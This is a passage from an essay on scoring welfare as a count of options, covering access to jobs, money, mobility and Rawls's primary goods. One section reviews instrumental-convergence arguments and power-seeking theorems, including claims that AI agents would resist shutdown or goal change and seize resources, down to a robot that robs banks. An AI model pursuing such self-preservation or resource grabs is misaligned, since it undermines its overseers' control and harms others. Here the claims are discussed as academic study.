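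Over short times, the increase can be larger than the square law predicts. In Dallas, increasing driving time from 10 to 20 minutes multiplies the number of reachable jobs by 6.6, which adds 2.7 bits. This is probably because drivers start on slow local streets before reaching faster roads, and because many people live some distance from jobs. In Los Angeles, 8 a.m. traffic reduced the number of jobs a driver could reach within 30 minutes by 63% compared with free-flowing traffic, a loss of 1.4 bits.

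Owen, Liu and Lind (2025) found that a typical Dallas worker could reach 9,567 jobs within 30 minutes by public transport in 2024, 929 more than in 2023. So in 2023 the car gave access to about 150 times as many jobs as public transport, a difference of 7.2 bits, which is more than the gap between walking and driving in Marta's example.

### Closer destinations and people without cars

The count depends on density as well as speed. Halving the distance to every destination makes destinations four times as dense, which adds 2 bits, the same as doubling everyone's speed. The Accessibility Observatory at the University of Minnesota assumes the same walking speed everywhere in its study *Access Across America*, so its figures for walking show the effect of density best. The study's summary for walking in 2024 ranks San Francisco second for jobs within reach on foot, although it has only the twelfth-highest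 employment. Dallas has the fourth-highest employment and ranks 19th.

Density can also affect access more than traffic does. The Observatory's *Ten years of measurement reveals evolution of destination access across America* reports that access to jobs rose in most large cities in 2024, even though congestion worsened in 47 of the 50 areas. Andrew Owen, who leads the research, concluded that coordinating transport projects with destinations can matter much more to the projects' success than reducing congestion.

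Faster travel can also push destinations apart. *Transportation, Accessibility, and the Built Environment* describes how more than 50 years of planning roads for fast driving contributed to spread-out development in the United States. Suppose driving speeds double and destinations spread out until they are a quarter as dense. A driver can still reach as many destinations, so her score doesn't change, but someone on foot can reach only a quarter as many and loses 2 bits, despite walking as fast as before. Planetizen's *Analyzing Accessibility Disparities* also connects sprawl with large gaps in access between drivers and non-drivers, and adds that the cost of a vehicle is a burden for low-income travellers.

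Karst Geurs and Bert van Wee call improving accessibility a principal goal of transport policy in their textbook chapter *Accessibility* (2023). Their 2004 review, *Accessibility evaluation of land-use and transport strategies*, divides accessibility into four components: where destinations are, how well the transport system connects them, when they are open and people are free, and what each individual needs and is able to do. A simple count of jobs covers the first two, and Hägerstrand's prism adds the third. Individual needs and abilities are the hardest to include. For example, the 1.3 million jobs within half an hour in Dallas are available only to residents who, in the words of the Accessibility Observatory, have "a car and the means to operate and park it".

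Rafael Pereira, Tim Schwanen and David Banister took up this fourth component in *Distributive justice and equity in transportation* (2017). Drawing on Rawls and Sen, they argued that planners should treat accessibility as a human capability, meaning something a person is really able to do. They wanted policy to guarantee a minimum level of access to essential destinations and to prioritize disadvantaged groups. Counting destinations can conflict with that aim because it gives essential ones no extra weight. If Marta can reach 200 places and none is a clinic, adding a clinic raises her score by 0.007 bits, the same as adding another shoe shop.

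Researchers have since tried to measure capabilities with Hägerstrand's tools. *Space-time accessibility supports participation in after-work leisure activities* (2025) treats a person's capability set as the number of leisure destinations she can visit between work and home. The score depends on where she lives and works, the speed of her main means of transport, and her time budget. This score is more personal than a city average, but two people with the same three inputs get the same score even if only one can afford a cinema ticket.

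The UK Department for Transport's *Transport connectivity metric* instead measures the opportunity to travel to destinations, weighted by how much people overall tend to go there. The department calculates scores for about 15 million squares of land in England and Wales, each 100 metres across, by purpose, means of travel and time of day. This weighting would deal with the shoe shop example, but it requires information about what people want. Average habits are also a poor guide for someone with unusual needs, such as a patient who has to get to a dialysis unit three times a week.

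### Moving away

Over a few years, Marta could also move to another town. Suppose there are sixteen towns with equally many jobs, so far apart that no job can be reached from more than one of them. Being able to live in any of them adds 4 bits to her score, because it gives her access to sixteen times as many jobs as living in one. As with money, the score counts her ability to move. Actually moving to a town just like her own adds nothing, however it affects her wages or friendships, and it lowers her score if she can't get her old home back.

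Housing costs reduce the number of towns she can choose from. If she can afford the rent in only four, she gains 2 bits instead of 4. Places with many good jobs tend to have expensive housing, so those may be the towns she can't afford. The economists Peter Ganong and Daniel Shoag argued in 2017 that high housing prices had discouraged less-skilled workers in particular from moving to richer parts of the United States.

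A border can rule out a move entirely. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) gives everyone the right to leave any country and to return to their own, but not to settle in another. If no other country will admit someone, the right to leave adds nothing to the count of places where they could live. Each country that would admit them raises that count, so people with the same right to leave can score very differently depending on their passports.

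Marta's ability to leave also affects people who stay. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between leaving an organisation in decline, which he called exit, and trying to improve it from within, which he called voice. The possibility of exit can strengthen voice, because a school has more reason to listen to parents who might take their children elsewhere. But it can also weaken voice if the people most able to press for improvements leave first. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railways, which performed badly despite competition from lorries. The customers most likely to complain had switched to lorries, and the railways had little reason to win them back because they could rely on public money.

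Hirschman returned to the subject in a 1993 essay on East Germany. For decades, departures and expulsions to the West had weakened the opposition by removing many of its likely leaders. But in 1989, the sight of so many people leaving helped bring others, including some who wanted to stay, onto the streets to demand change. Whether exit strengthens or weakens voice therefore depends on who leaves and how those who remain respond.

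A score for one person leaves out how her mobility affects other people's options. Suppose ten families can get the village school improved, but only if they all stay and press for it. If Marta's family gets a car and uses a school in the next town, her score may rise, but the other nine families lose the option of a better school. Adding up the scores of all ten would capture that loss only if the model of the world included how her leaving affects the others.

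### Turning money into mobility

Money buys mobility in the form of cars, train tickets and rental deposits. Some countries also grant residence to foreigners who invest enough. Mobility also makes money more useful, because it increases the number of goods a person can choose from.

Suppose the shop in the next town sells three other goods, soap, rope and lamps, also at one coin each, and the bus there and back costs two coins. With ten coins, Marta could buy 286 different bundles at home, a score of 8.16 bits. The bus raises this to 3,124 bundles, or 11.61 bits, even after allowing for the fare. Two extra coins without the bus would have added only 0.67 bits. If she has no coins, even a free bus adds nothing to what she can buy. So each resource raises the score more when a person also has some of the other.

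Earning the money for a car takes time. In *Energy and Equity* (1974), the social critic Ivan Illich calculated that the typical American man spent 1,600 hours a year driving his car and earning the money for it. He covered 7,500 miles, which is less than five miles an hour. This average understates how far a car can take someone on a particular evening, but the hours of work do reduce the time left for travel. If Marta has an hour free each day and has to work half of it to pay for the car, she can drive for 30 minutes instead of walking for 60. The car then makes her reachable area 25 times as large instead of 100 times, and adds 4.64 bits instead of 6.64.

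A person can turn mobility back into money by taking a better-paid job farther away or selling her goods in more towns. This is usually slower than turning money into mobility by buying a ticket. Marta can sell her car, but she can't sell her driving licence or her right to live in another country, and she has to travel to earn anything from them.

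## Do instrumental-convergence arguments show that these means serve almost any goal?

Money and mobility score well on an option count because people can use them for many purposes. Some researchers who study AI risk make a similar claim about machines. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means, such as money, energy or computing power. (The political philosopher John Rawls made a parallel claim about what citizens need.) If resources help with almost any goal a machine could have, they presumably help with almost any human goal too, so it might be right for a measure to score them highly.

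### The informal argument

Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, guard their goals against change and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a robot whose only goal concerns chess. The robot would still benefit from more computing power and from money for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks.

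Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued more generally that some means would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Besides resources, his list includes survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence and better technology. His argument about resources is much like Simmel's about money. With mature technology, an agent could turn space, matter and energy into whatever it needed for almost any goal. Even an agent that only wanted to make 32 paperclips could use extra resources to keep checking that it had made 32.

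### Power as an average over goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this argument into theorems. Their agent moves between a finite number of states. A reward function gives each state a number, and the agent follows the best possible plan for collecting reward. To measure how much power a state gives the agent, they draw a reward function at random, work out how well the agent could do from that state, and average over all the draws:

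$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

$V^*_R$ is the maximum discounted reward the agent can collect from state $s$ onwards, and $\gamma$ is the agent's patience, from 0 (only the next step matters) to 1 (all later steps matter equally). The formula subtracts $R(s)$, the reward for the state the agent is already in, because the agent has no control over that reward. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

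Suppose Marta's aunt offers her either a place in the village bakery or a sum of money, and she can't change her mind later. The bakery leads to one end state, a life as a baker. The money would let her train as a nurse, a mechanic or a teacher. If the four lives have rewards drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, each is equally likely to be the best, so the money is the better choice with probability 3/4. The highest of $k$ such draws is $k/(k+1)$ on average, so if she is fully patient, the money gives her a POWER of 3/4 and the bakery gives her 1/2. The numbers are the same if the aunt offers a one-way ticket to any of three towns instead of the money, because the ticket also leads to three end states and the bakery to only one.

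The theorems also cover rewards that aren't independent. A reward function might make the bakery best by giving 10 for baking, 6 for nursing, 3 for mending engines and 1 for teaching. If we swap the rewards for baking and nursing, the money becomes best. Every such function has a partner like this, so functions that make the bakery best can't be in the majority. These four rewards can be assigned to the four lives in 24 ways, and the bakery is best in only six.

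Turner and colleagues prove that if one branch contains a copy of everything in a second, the first is best for at least as many rearrangements of any reward function as the second. An agent that maximises its average reward over a long future therefore tends to head for the larger set of end states. They apply this mainly to shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who dies ends up in a single "game over" state, while one who stays alive can reach thousands of others, so staying alive is best for most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's score. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that patient agents will accumulate resources.

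### Another way of counting options

The 3/4 in Marta's example is the $k/n$ from the earlier argument about random preferences, with $k = 3$ and $n = 4$. Treating every rearrangement of the rewards alike also has the same effect as the axioms behind the earlier measures, which made the score independent of which options or goals a person has. So the theorem can't independently confirm that counting options tracks welfare, because it rests on an assumption about goals that guarantees counting options will work.

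This count, like the others, depends on how one describes the world. Suppose bakers can choose from nine colours of apron, and the description treats each colour as a separate end state with its own random reward. The bakery then has nine of the twelve end states, so it is the better choice with probability 3/4, even though the aunt's offer hasn't changed.

POWER and a count in bits both rank a larger budget higher, but POWER can rise much less as the budget grows. If each bundle of goods has its own random reward between 0 and 1, Marta's 286 bundles with ten coins give her a POWER of 0.9965, and her 1,771 bundles with twenty coins give her 0.9994. Doubling her money added 2.63 bits to her empowerment, but it adds only 0.003 to her POWER, because with ten coins she could already expect a reward close to the maximum.

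Turner and colleagues acknowledge that POWER depends on the distribution of reward functions. If every function in the distribution rewards only baking, the bakery gives the most power. They weight each rearrangement equally when they refer to "most" reward functions, but note that some may be more likely in practice, partly because designers try to specify good reward functions. They also assume that the agent plans perfectly, which would mean that anyone who buys a lottery ticket has the power to win, since some ticket is the winning one. They therefore offer a version of POWER based on the best plan the agent knows. If Marta could enter any of five trades but knows about only three, this version gives her 3/4 instead of 5/6.

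Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that the leading theorems face five challenges. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to their conclusion but thinks the theorems rely on fairly specific assumptions about agents' goals and the decisions they face.

### Patience, risk and cost

In the bakery example, Marta cares about where she ends up and not about how long it takes. Suppose instead that training takes a year, which has its own random reward, while she can start at the bakery at once. If each year matters $\gamma$ times as much to her as the one before, the money is the better choice with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{\gamma}{4}$. This is 50% if she cares only about the coming year ($\gamma = 0$), 62.5% at $\gamma = 0.5$, and 72.5% at $\gamma = 0.9$.

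Whether Marta can undo the choice also matters. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move from either of two states to the other in one step, the states' POWER differs by at most $1-\gamma$ when rewards lie between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the difference is at most 0.01. If Marta could swap the bakery place for the money a year later, taking it would barely reduce her power.

Going where there are more options can also take a person out of their way. Suppose trains run from the city to three towns, and from a nearer station to only two of them. The city gives Marta more options, but if she is equally likely to want any of the three towns, the nearer station is the better choice two-thirds of the time. Turner and colleagues construct an environment with the same numbers. One action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and the other to 2/3, but the action that leads to less POWER is best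 with probability 2/3.

A resource may be useful to have but not worth getting. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, criticises Bostrom for inferring that agents will pursue a resource from the fact that it would be useful to have. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. An agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would keep you waiting if it stopped to gather resources first. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) draws the same distinction, and adds that agents have several goals and won't always sacrifice the rest for one of them. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a related point about states, which may seek power without destroying every rival, because they may also care somewhat about people elsewhere.

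Bostrom acknowledges that agents without easy ways to acquire resources may not find them worth the investment, and nearly everyone who works for a living is in that position.

*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to serve a goal. If something serves a goal whenever it makes success slightly more likely, a free lottery ticket serves almost every goal. Gallow makes a similar point with birthday candles, which are also useful to have if they're free. Money serves almost any goal in this weak sense, but we can't infer from this how much of anything else a person should give up for money.

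Tarsney works out when more power is worth choosing, using what he calls random agents. These maximise expected utility, have goals drawn without favouring any outcome, and choose at random when two options are equally good. His results depend on how the two positions compare:

- One position may offer everything the other does and more. If the aunt's money could also buy the bakery place, Marta could never do worse by taking it. A random agent would take it with probability 7/8, since in the one case in four where baking is best, it would be indifferent.
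- One position may be better in every direction, so that whatever the agent could achieve before, it can now do slightly better. A random agent is then practically certain to choose this position, and would accept some cost or risk to get it.
- One position may offer a larger set of different options, like the money and the bakery in the original example. A random agent is at least as likely to choose this position, but sometimes no more likely.

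The last result is surprising, but a version of Tarsney's example with job schemes makes it easier to see. One scheme gives Marta a 1/2 chance of becoming a baker, 1/3 of becoming a nurse and 1/6 of becoming a fisher. The other lets her choose between two sets of chances for the same jobs, in the same order: (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) or (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Her chance of fishing is always the same, so only baking and nursing matter. She takes the first scheme if she prefers baking and the second if she prefers nursing. She is equally likely to choose either scheme, even though the second offers more options.

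Money is one of Tarsney's examples of a resource that could make a position better in every direction, though he admits that this "involves quite a bit of idealization". Most choices close off some possibilities while opening others, so his first two results don't apply to them. The results are more useful for predicting what an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power will do than for predicting how a person will choose between a bakery and a training course. An agent that could bring about anything would have every option that any other position offers.

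Risk also weakens the tendency. Suppose the training college fails with probability $p$, leaving Marta with a life worth 0. If rewards are independent and uniform, the money is the better choice with probability $\tfrac34(1-p)$, so a one-in-three risk makes the odds even.

### Do random desires favour resources?

Gallow studies an imaginary superintelligence whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. In any single decision between two acts, it is as likely to prefer one as the other, even if one would make it rich. But this result is weaker evidence against instrumental convergence than it may seem, because money is useful only to an agent that has a later decision in which to spend it.

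Gallow does find a tendency to keep options open in sequences of decisions. Suppose someone offers the agent a different prize each day for four days, and the agent can either take the day's prize, which ends the game, or wait. The first prize is its favourite with probability 1/4, so it waits on the first day with probability 3/4, the same figure as for Marta and the money.

Gallow denies that this is a tendency to seek resources, or even to survive. In another of his examples, an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which gives it the same choice again if it lives. Playing could lead to many more choices, so an agent with random desires is likely to play. He also finds that such agents tend to prefer plans that leave less to chance, which can work against keeping options open. In an online discussion of the paper, Gallow said he had no idea which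 tendency would be stronger in a case a reader raised.

His results depend on another strong assumption, that learning how much the agent likes some outcomes reveals nothing about how much it likes others. This is rarely true of people's preferences. For example, someone who would enjoy owning a bakery with fifty coins in the till would probably enjoy owning it with sixty.

### Using means and maximising them

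Even if agents with almost any goal would seek money, it wouldn't follow that more money is always better for them. An agent with a goal acquires means in order to use them. In Gallow's game, it waits for its favourite prize and takes it. An agent rewarded instead for the number of prizes still open to it would pass up the first two, because waiting leaves more prizes open than taking one, and would then be indifferent between the third and the fourth. It would get the prize it would have liked best only a quarter of the time, the same as if it had picked at random.

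The same thing happens to Marta's score. Taking the money gives her a POWER of 3/4, and once she becomes a nurse for good, her POWER falls to 1/2, the same as if she had taken the bakery place. The theorem predicts that she will take the money because she will later give up this power for the life she wants most. An agent rewarded for POWER itself would put off the choice forever if it could, which is another form of the never-spend problem.

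Bostrom's version of the thesis separates means from ends in this way. He expects agents to pursue resources and then use them to realise their final goals. His paperclip maker might never stop acquiring resources, but only if acquiring them has no downside for it and it has nothing better to do. It would continue only because it could use the resources for further checks, each making it slightly more certain that it has its 32 paperclips. By contrast, an agent rewarded for resources would keep acquiring them even if it had no use for them.

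Bostrom also mentions an animal that gives up a means once it has served its purpose. The sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain, which it no longer needs. An option-counting measure would record a large loss when the larva settles, even though it was swimming to find a rock.

### Why a person is not a random draw

The theorems assume we know nothing about the agent's goals. Suppose Marta has lived in her village for thirty years, cares for her father there, and wants to run the bakery where her mother worked. If her goals were drawn at random, she would be just as likely to want, equally strongly, to mend engines in a town she had never visited. But people's attachments come largely from where they have lived and whom they have lived with, which a random draw ignores.

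Her preferences among the alternatives are also related. Suppose all three courses would mean living in the city, and how much she likes the city determines how much she would like any of them. The three end states then have the same reward and count as one, so the money is the better choice half the time instead of three-quarters.

Knowing what she wants makes a larger difference. Suppose her favourite of the four lives is worth 10 to her and each of the others is worth 4. If we think all four are equally likely to be her favourite, the bakery is worth 5.5 on average and the money 8.5. If we are 90% sure she wants to bake, the bakery is worth 9.4 and the money 4.6. The option count is the same in both cases: zero bits for the bakery and 1.58 for the money. Weighting each life by how likely she is to want it would remove the disagreement if we could find out the weights.

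Marta may have stayed in one place for thirty years because she could never afford to leave, so an observer who assumed that she was content could do her real harm. The random draw is a better model of a newborn child, because nobody knows her tastes yet. Savings are usually a better present for the child than a place in a bakery. The argument for keeping all her options open gets weaker as she grows up and settles on what she wants, but it never disappears, since she may still change her mind.

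## Are money and mobility neutral between ways of life?

Savings suit a newborn child because nobody knows yet what she will want. John Rawls based a theory of justice on a similar ignorance, asking what rules people would choose for their society if they didn't know who they would be in it. He argued that they would want more income, freedom and a few other things, whatever they turned out to care about. Critics soon objected that these things suit some lives better than others. If the critics are right, a score that depends heavily on money and mobility isn't neutral either.

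### Choosing without knowing one's plan

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1971) called this imaginary choice the original position. The people in it choose from behind a veil of ignorance. They understand economics and psychology in general, but they don't know their own class, talents or plan of life (what they want to do with their lives as a whole).

This seems to leave them no basis for choosing. Rawls's solution was to appeal to what he called primary goods, which "normally have a use whatever a person's plan of life" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls*). Someone who doesn't know her plan would prefer more of these goods to fewer, since an extra unit might help and she could turn it down if it didn't.

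Rawls (1982), in *Social Unity and Primary Goods*, lists five kinds:

- basic liberties, such as freedom of thought, conscience and association
- freedom of movement and choice of occupation, against a background of diverse opportunities
- the powers that come with offices and positions of responsibility
- income and wealth
- the social bases of self-respect, meaning the features of institutions that help citizens feel their own worth

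Rawls describes income and wealth as all-purpose means with an exchange value, which is close to what Simmel wrote about money. His list of primary goods also includes free movement and choice of occupation, because people need them to pursue their aims and to act on a decision to change them. Mobility in the practical sense therefore falls partly under these rights and partly under income and wealth. A law against leaving the district would take away Marta's freedom of movement, while the loss of her car would count only as a loss of wealth. Social mobility, the chance of rising into a better-off group, isn't on the list.

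The goods also differ in rank. Everyone gets the same basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, and society may not trade these for lower-ranked goods. Only the remaining goods may be distributed unequally. In the simplest version of the theory, Rawls compares people by income and wealth alone. Inequalities are then acceptable if they make the lifetime prospects of the least advantaged group as good as possible.

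### Lives that the list may not suit

According to Kis (2002), in *Behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Rawls's argument requires that nobody holds an ideal of life that conflicts with having more primary goods and matters more to her than having them. If some people hold such an ideal, the choosers can't rule out being among them, so they can't know that having more primary goods would be better for them.

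Adina Schwartz and Thomas Nagel both argued in 1973 that such people exist, and Adrian Piper summarises their objections in *Rawls's Instrumentalism*. Schwartz argued that choosers who want more wealth would help to create a society based on that desire, which would be unacceptable to someone who then discovered that she was a socialist. Being free to turn down the extra money doesn't fully answer this objection, because a socialist who gives away half her wages still has to live among institutions that other people designed to increase wages.

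Nagel objected that primary goods favour individualistic plans over those that depend on relationships between people. Once the veil of ignorance lifts, some people may find that they have agreed to arrangements that go against their deepest convictions.

Option counts have the same bias, and it can be large. Suppose the eleven households in Marta's village vote on whether to spend their common fund of 110 coins on a village hall. If each of the other ten is equally likely to vote either way, Marta's vote is decisive with probability $\binom{10}{5}/2^{10}$, or about 0.25. On the measure that Basteck and Lojkine apply to voting, she has 1.25 outcomes open to her on average, or 0.3 bits. Her empowerment is lower still, at 0.04 bits. If the village instead divides the fund equally, none of the households can build a hall, but each gets ten coins and can choose among 286 bundles. Each household's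 score is then 8.16 bits, almost eight bits higher than under the vote.

The households could pool their coins again, but all eleven would now have to agree, and a model that allowed for this would add only one outcome, the hall, to Marta's 286. Someone whose idea of a good life centres on running things jointly with her neighbours has lost most of what she cared about, yet the measure barely reflects that loss.

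Piper points out that these objections assume the people in the original position are the same people who later live in the society, with convictions to discover and choices to regret. That reading of Rawls's thought experiment is debatable, but the assumption is plainly true when the person being scored is Marta, who already has convictions.

Kis adds a dispute about self-respect. Rawls thought self-respect came partly from public recognition of equal rights and partly from associations that people join freely. Someone with a more communal outlook may think that a person's worth comes from belonging to a group she was born into, with its own traditions. Kis stresses that they disagree about what self-respect ought to rest on, so finding out which arrangement makes people feel better wouldn't settle the dispute.

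Some parts of life may be more open to a common standard than others. Stuart Hampshire, whose essay *Morality and Convention* appeared in the same collection as Rawls's, thought that memories and local attachments shape people's desires everywhere, but most strongly in family and sexual relationships and less in property relations, where calculation plays a larger part. Every society also has to deal with its dead in a fitting way, but what is fitting may differ from place to place. If Hampshire is right, money is closest to neutral when people are dealing with property, and least reliable as a guide to family life, friendship or mourning.

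### When enough is enough

The political theorist Anthony de Jasay raised a different difficulty in *Egalitarianism as Prudence*. If a plan of life is definite, like climbing a particular mountain, primary goods are like climbing boots. A climber needs one pair and has no use for a second. Rawls wrote that primary goods meet needs and not desires, which suggests that people need enough of them and no more. Yet he wanted society to raise the prospects of the least advantaged as far as possible. De Jasay concluded that we can't take Rawls's talk of needs literally, and that his choosers must simply want more, though less urgently once they have a decent amount.

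Rawls has a better answer than de Jasay allows, because people who don't yet know their plans have a reason to want more money. Suppose Marta's plan is equally likely to need any whole number of coins from 1 to 100. Each extra coin up to the hundredth then raises her chance of having enough by one percentage point, so she should want more even though every plan she might have needs only a limited number. Once she knows her plan, she no longer has this reason, because a 41st coin does not help her with a bakery that costs 40.

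An option count has no such limit. In the shop with three goods, the fortieth coin, which makes the bakery possible, adds 0.10 bits. The next forty coins add 2.90 bits but don't help her plan. De Jasay's objection is therefore much more damaging to a count applied to a known person than to Rawls.

### Rawls's replies

Rawls replied to his critics in *Fairness to Goodness* (1975) that wealth, in his sense, meant command over things that people can exchange, which a church or a cooperative can have as well as an individual. This is a reasonable reply to Nagel, since the village's common fund is also wealth. But defenders of a measure that credits each person only with what she could bring about herself can't use it.

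By 1982, Rawls had changed his justification for the list of primary goods. He now described them as what people need as free and equal citizens, and denied that the list came from a survey of what people usually want. He said that there may be few aims, if any, that everyone shares. Such a citizen has two overriding interests: to develop and use her sense of justice, and to be able to form, revise and pursue an idea of a good life. Schwartz's socialist may not want more wealth, but she needs freedom of conscience and some income to live as a citizen.

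The new justification also limits what the list can be used for. Rawls says that primary goods are for judging a society's basic institutions, and that whether they suit other purposes is "another matter entirely". He compares this with other kinds of judgement, such as choosing a birthday present from close knowledge of what the person would like, or a doctor's judgement of what a patient needs to get well. He adds that a person's share of primary goods isn't meant to measure her well-being.

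He also had to explain why equal shares are fair to people with unequal wants. One person is content with milk, bread and beans, while another is miserable without expensive wines. With equal incomes, they won't be equally satisfied. Rawls replied that adults can adjust their tastes to the income they can reasonably expect, so it would be unfair to take money from people with modest tastes to pay for costly ones. Society is responsible for providing fair shares, and citizens are responsible for fitting their aims to them. (He set aside people with special medical needs, whom Sen's criticism of primary goods chiefly concerns.)

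None of this helps someone who measures welfare by counting options. Holding the wine lover responsible for his tastes may justify giving him no extra money, but it doesn't show that he is doing as well as his neighbour. Rawls can accept the difference in satisfaction because he never claimed to measure it.

Kis thinks that Rawls gave up too much in his later work to reach his answer. That work addresses citizens of constitutional democracies, who already share certain ideas about freedom and equality, so it can't show that their institutions are better than the alternatives. Supporters of option counting intend it to apply more widely, to anyone with a set of possible actions.

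### Keeping a plan open to change

Allen Buchanan defended primary goods in 1975 without relying on Rawls's idea of a citizen. As Kis reports the argument, a rational person knows that her idea of a good life could be mistaken, just as a scientific theory could be. She therefore wants free speech, which helps her find out if she is wrong, and wealth, which helps her act on what she learns because she can use it in almost any new plan. This resembles Kreps's case for flexibility, but Buchanan's person expects to correct her beliefs about what is good, not just discover her tastes.

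Kis replies with the example of an ascetic who thinks that, with so much misery in the world, the only life worth living is to work hard and give away everything beyond bare subsistence. The ascetic admits he might become a hedonist in old age, but if he saves for that possibility, he is already failing to live by his convictions. In Kis's view, whether to save is an ethical choice that no neutral rule of prudence can settle.

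Kis goes too far when he treats keeping a reserve as a sign of weak commitment. People who are confident that their house won't burn down still insure it, and they can also insure against being wrong about their values. But his objection holds when keeping a reserve would itself defeat the person's plan, as it does for the ascetic. The ascetic has good reason to want a high income, since it would let him give more away. But he can't consistently want to keep the money, and a daily count of his options is highest just before he gives it away.

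Some people even want to stop themselves from changing their minds. Kis recalls the philosopher Derek Parfit's story of a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. He expects to become more conservative with age, so he signs a document that gives the land away and that only his wife can revoke. This is a pure loss for him in an option count, although it may be the most important thing he ever does for his ideals.

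In 1989 Will Kymlicka defended the distribution of primary goods against the charge that it is biased against communal lives. He argued that a socialist community also needs land, buildings and money to get started, and that if its founders can't persuade enough people to join and contribute, this is because others have freely judged that way of life less attractive. The cost of a life that needs many participants depends on what other people want, but Kymlicka didn't think this made the distribution biased.

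Kis answers that people may lose a communal order without rejecting it. Suppose villagers by custom give their surplus flour to neighbours who are short, and count on the same help in a bad year. One good autumn, Marta sells her surplus in town instead, thinking of it as an exception and assuming the custom will survive. If most of her neighbours reason the same way, nobody has flour to give the following year, and those who run short have to borrow. Everyone now depends on the market, though no one decided to replace the old system. The example shows that we can't infer from the end of a custom that people preferred to live without it. Kis offers it as a model of how such a change could happen, so it doesn't prove that communal economies usually end this way.

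An option count would probably rise with each sale, because ten coins have a definite set of uses, while the uses of a neighbour's unspoken obligation to help are hard to list. A good enough model of the village would assign some value to the obligation and might predict the collapse. Without such a model, the count rises with Marta's first sale for the same reason that she was tempted to sell.

### Neutral aims and unequal effects

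The two sides in this dispute don't always mean the same thing by "neutral". A policy has neutrality of aim if it isn't meant to favour any way of life, and neutrality of effect if it leaves different ways of life equally likely to succeed. Lehning (1990), in *Liberalism and Capabilities*, contrasts Rawls's goal of an equal opportunity to pursue any permissible way of life with Joseph Raz's stronger formulation, an equal prospect of realising it. Lehning himself settles for a reasonable opportunity. Rawls doesn't count a plan to oppress others as permissible.

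In *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good*, Rawls (1988) defended neutrality of aim but gave up neutrality of effect as impracticable, because any set of institutions will help some ways of life attract followers and make others harder to keep up. He denied that this made his theory arbitrarily biased towards individualism.

The plain option count is extremely neutral in aim, because it ignores what the options are. Listing forty kinds of shop and one kind of religious service would introduce a preference, but a careful designer could honestly say that the count wasn't meant to favour anyone.

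An option-counting measure is not neutral in its effects. Rawls imagines a society in which one group values gentleness and the contemplation of nature, while the other enjoys risk, competition and rivalry. Suppose a member of each group gets a motorbike. Both can now reach the same additional places, so their scores rise equally. The motorbike gives the one who enjoys risk most of what he needs to race, but the one who values nature wanted a quiet marsh. She can't buy that with her share, and the marsh gets noisier with every motorbike that someone else receives.

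Rawls could rightly say that no constitution can guarantee her a quiet marsh. He could add that his theory doesn't rank the two lives, since he thought that they had no common basis for comparison and that the state in a just society doesn't evaluate them at all. But someone who treats an option count as a measure of welfare does rank them. If the racer has one more bit than the contemplative person, the measure implies that he is better off. A legislator who didn't intend to favour racers has a good defence, but that lack of intent is no evidence that this ranking is correct.

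### One list or one number

The largest difference between the two projects is that Rawls keeps a list of primary goods instead of reducing them to one. Kis considers what would happen if there were only one, using an idea from the legal theorist Bruce Ackerman. This good, manna, is infinitely divisible and can turn into any object a person might want. Manna fits every way of life by definition, which would seem to settle the argument about bias. But people who wanted as much manna as possible could no longer put liberty first, because they would have to give up a liberty whenever that brought them more manna.

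Bits work in much the same way. Suppose Marta can follow any of eight faiths, which adds 3 bits to her score if this choice is independent of her shopping. A law then forces her to follow one particular faith. In the shop with three goods, having twenty-two coins instead of ten would make up the loss, because the number of bundles rises from 286 to 2,300, slightly more than eight times as many. Rawls's principles rule out this exchange at any price because he treats the basic liberties as inalienable. Even an agreement that Marta signed willingly would be void.

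Self-respect, which Rawls called perhaps the most important primary good, is even harder to fit into the total. If Marta's village publicly treats her as an equal, she may pursue her plans with more confidence, but the number of bundles, trades and towns open to her can be the same as in a village that looks down on her. The count differs only if the contempt makes some outcome unavailable to her, or if the description of the world includes respect.

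Once offices, income and self-respect can all vary, Rawls needs an index to weigh them against each other, a problem he left unsolved in 1982. An option count supplies weights automatically, but they depend on how finely someone has divided each part of life into separate outcomes. Distinguishing many kinds of candles and notebooks is no reason to think that they matter more than self-respect.

Rawls also didn't want totals to rise without end. His principle for income and wealth concerns the prospects of the least advantaged, and it applies only once liberties and opportunities are secure. He said it doesn't require continual economic growth, and he left room for John Stuart Mill's idea of a just society that has stopped accumulating capital. Heitzig and Potham also favour those with the least power, but their measure still counts each further increase in one person's power as a gain, and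 it has no point at which she has a fair share and the rest is up to her.

Option counts come closest to Rawls when public bodies use them to set a minimum. A transport authority that guarantees every district a bus to a clinic, a school and a few thousand jobs can argue, as Rawls did, that citizens need a certain amount of access whatever their plans, and that it should not judge what they do with it. It doesn't need to claim that each additional destination makes its passengers' lives go better. Someone who scores one known person's life can't use that defence, because he could ask her what she wants.

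## Does the same sum give everyone the same options?

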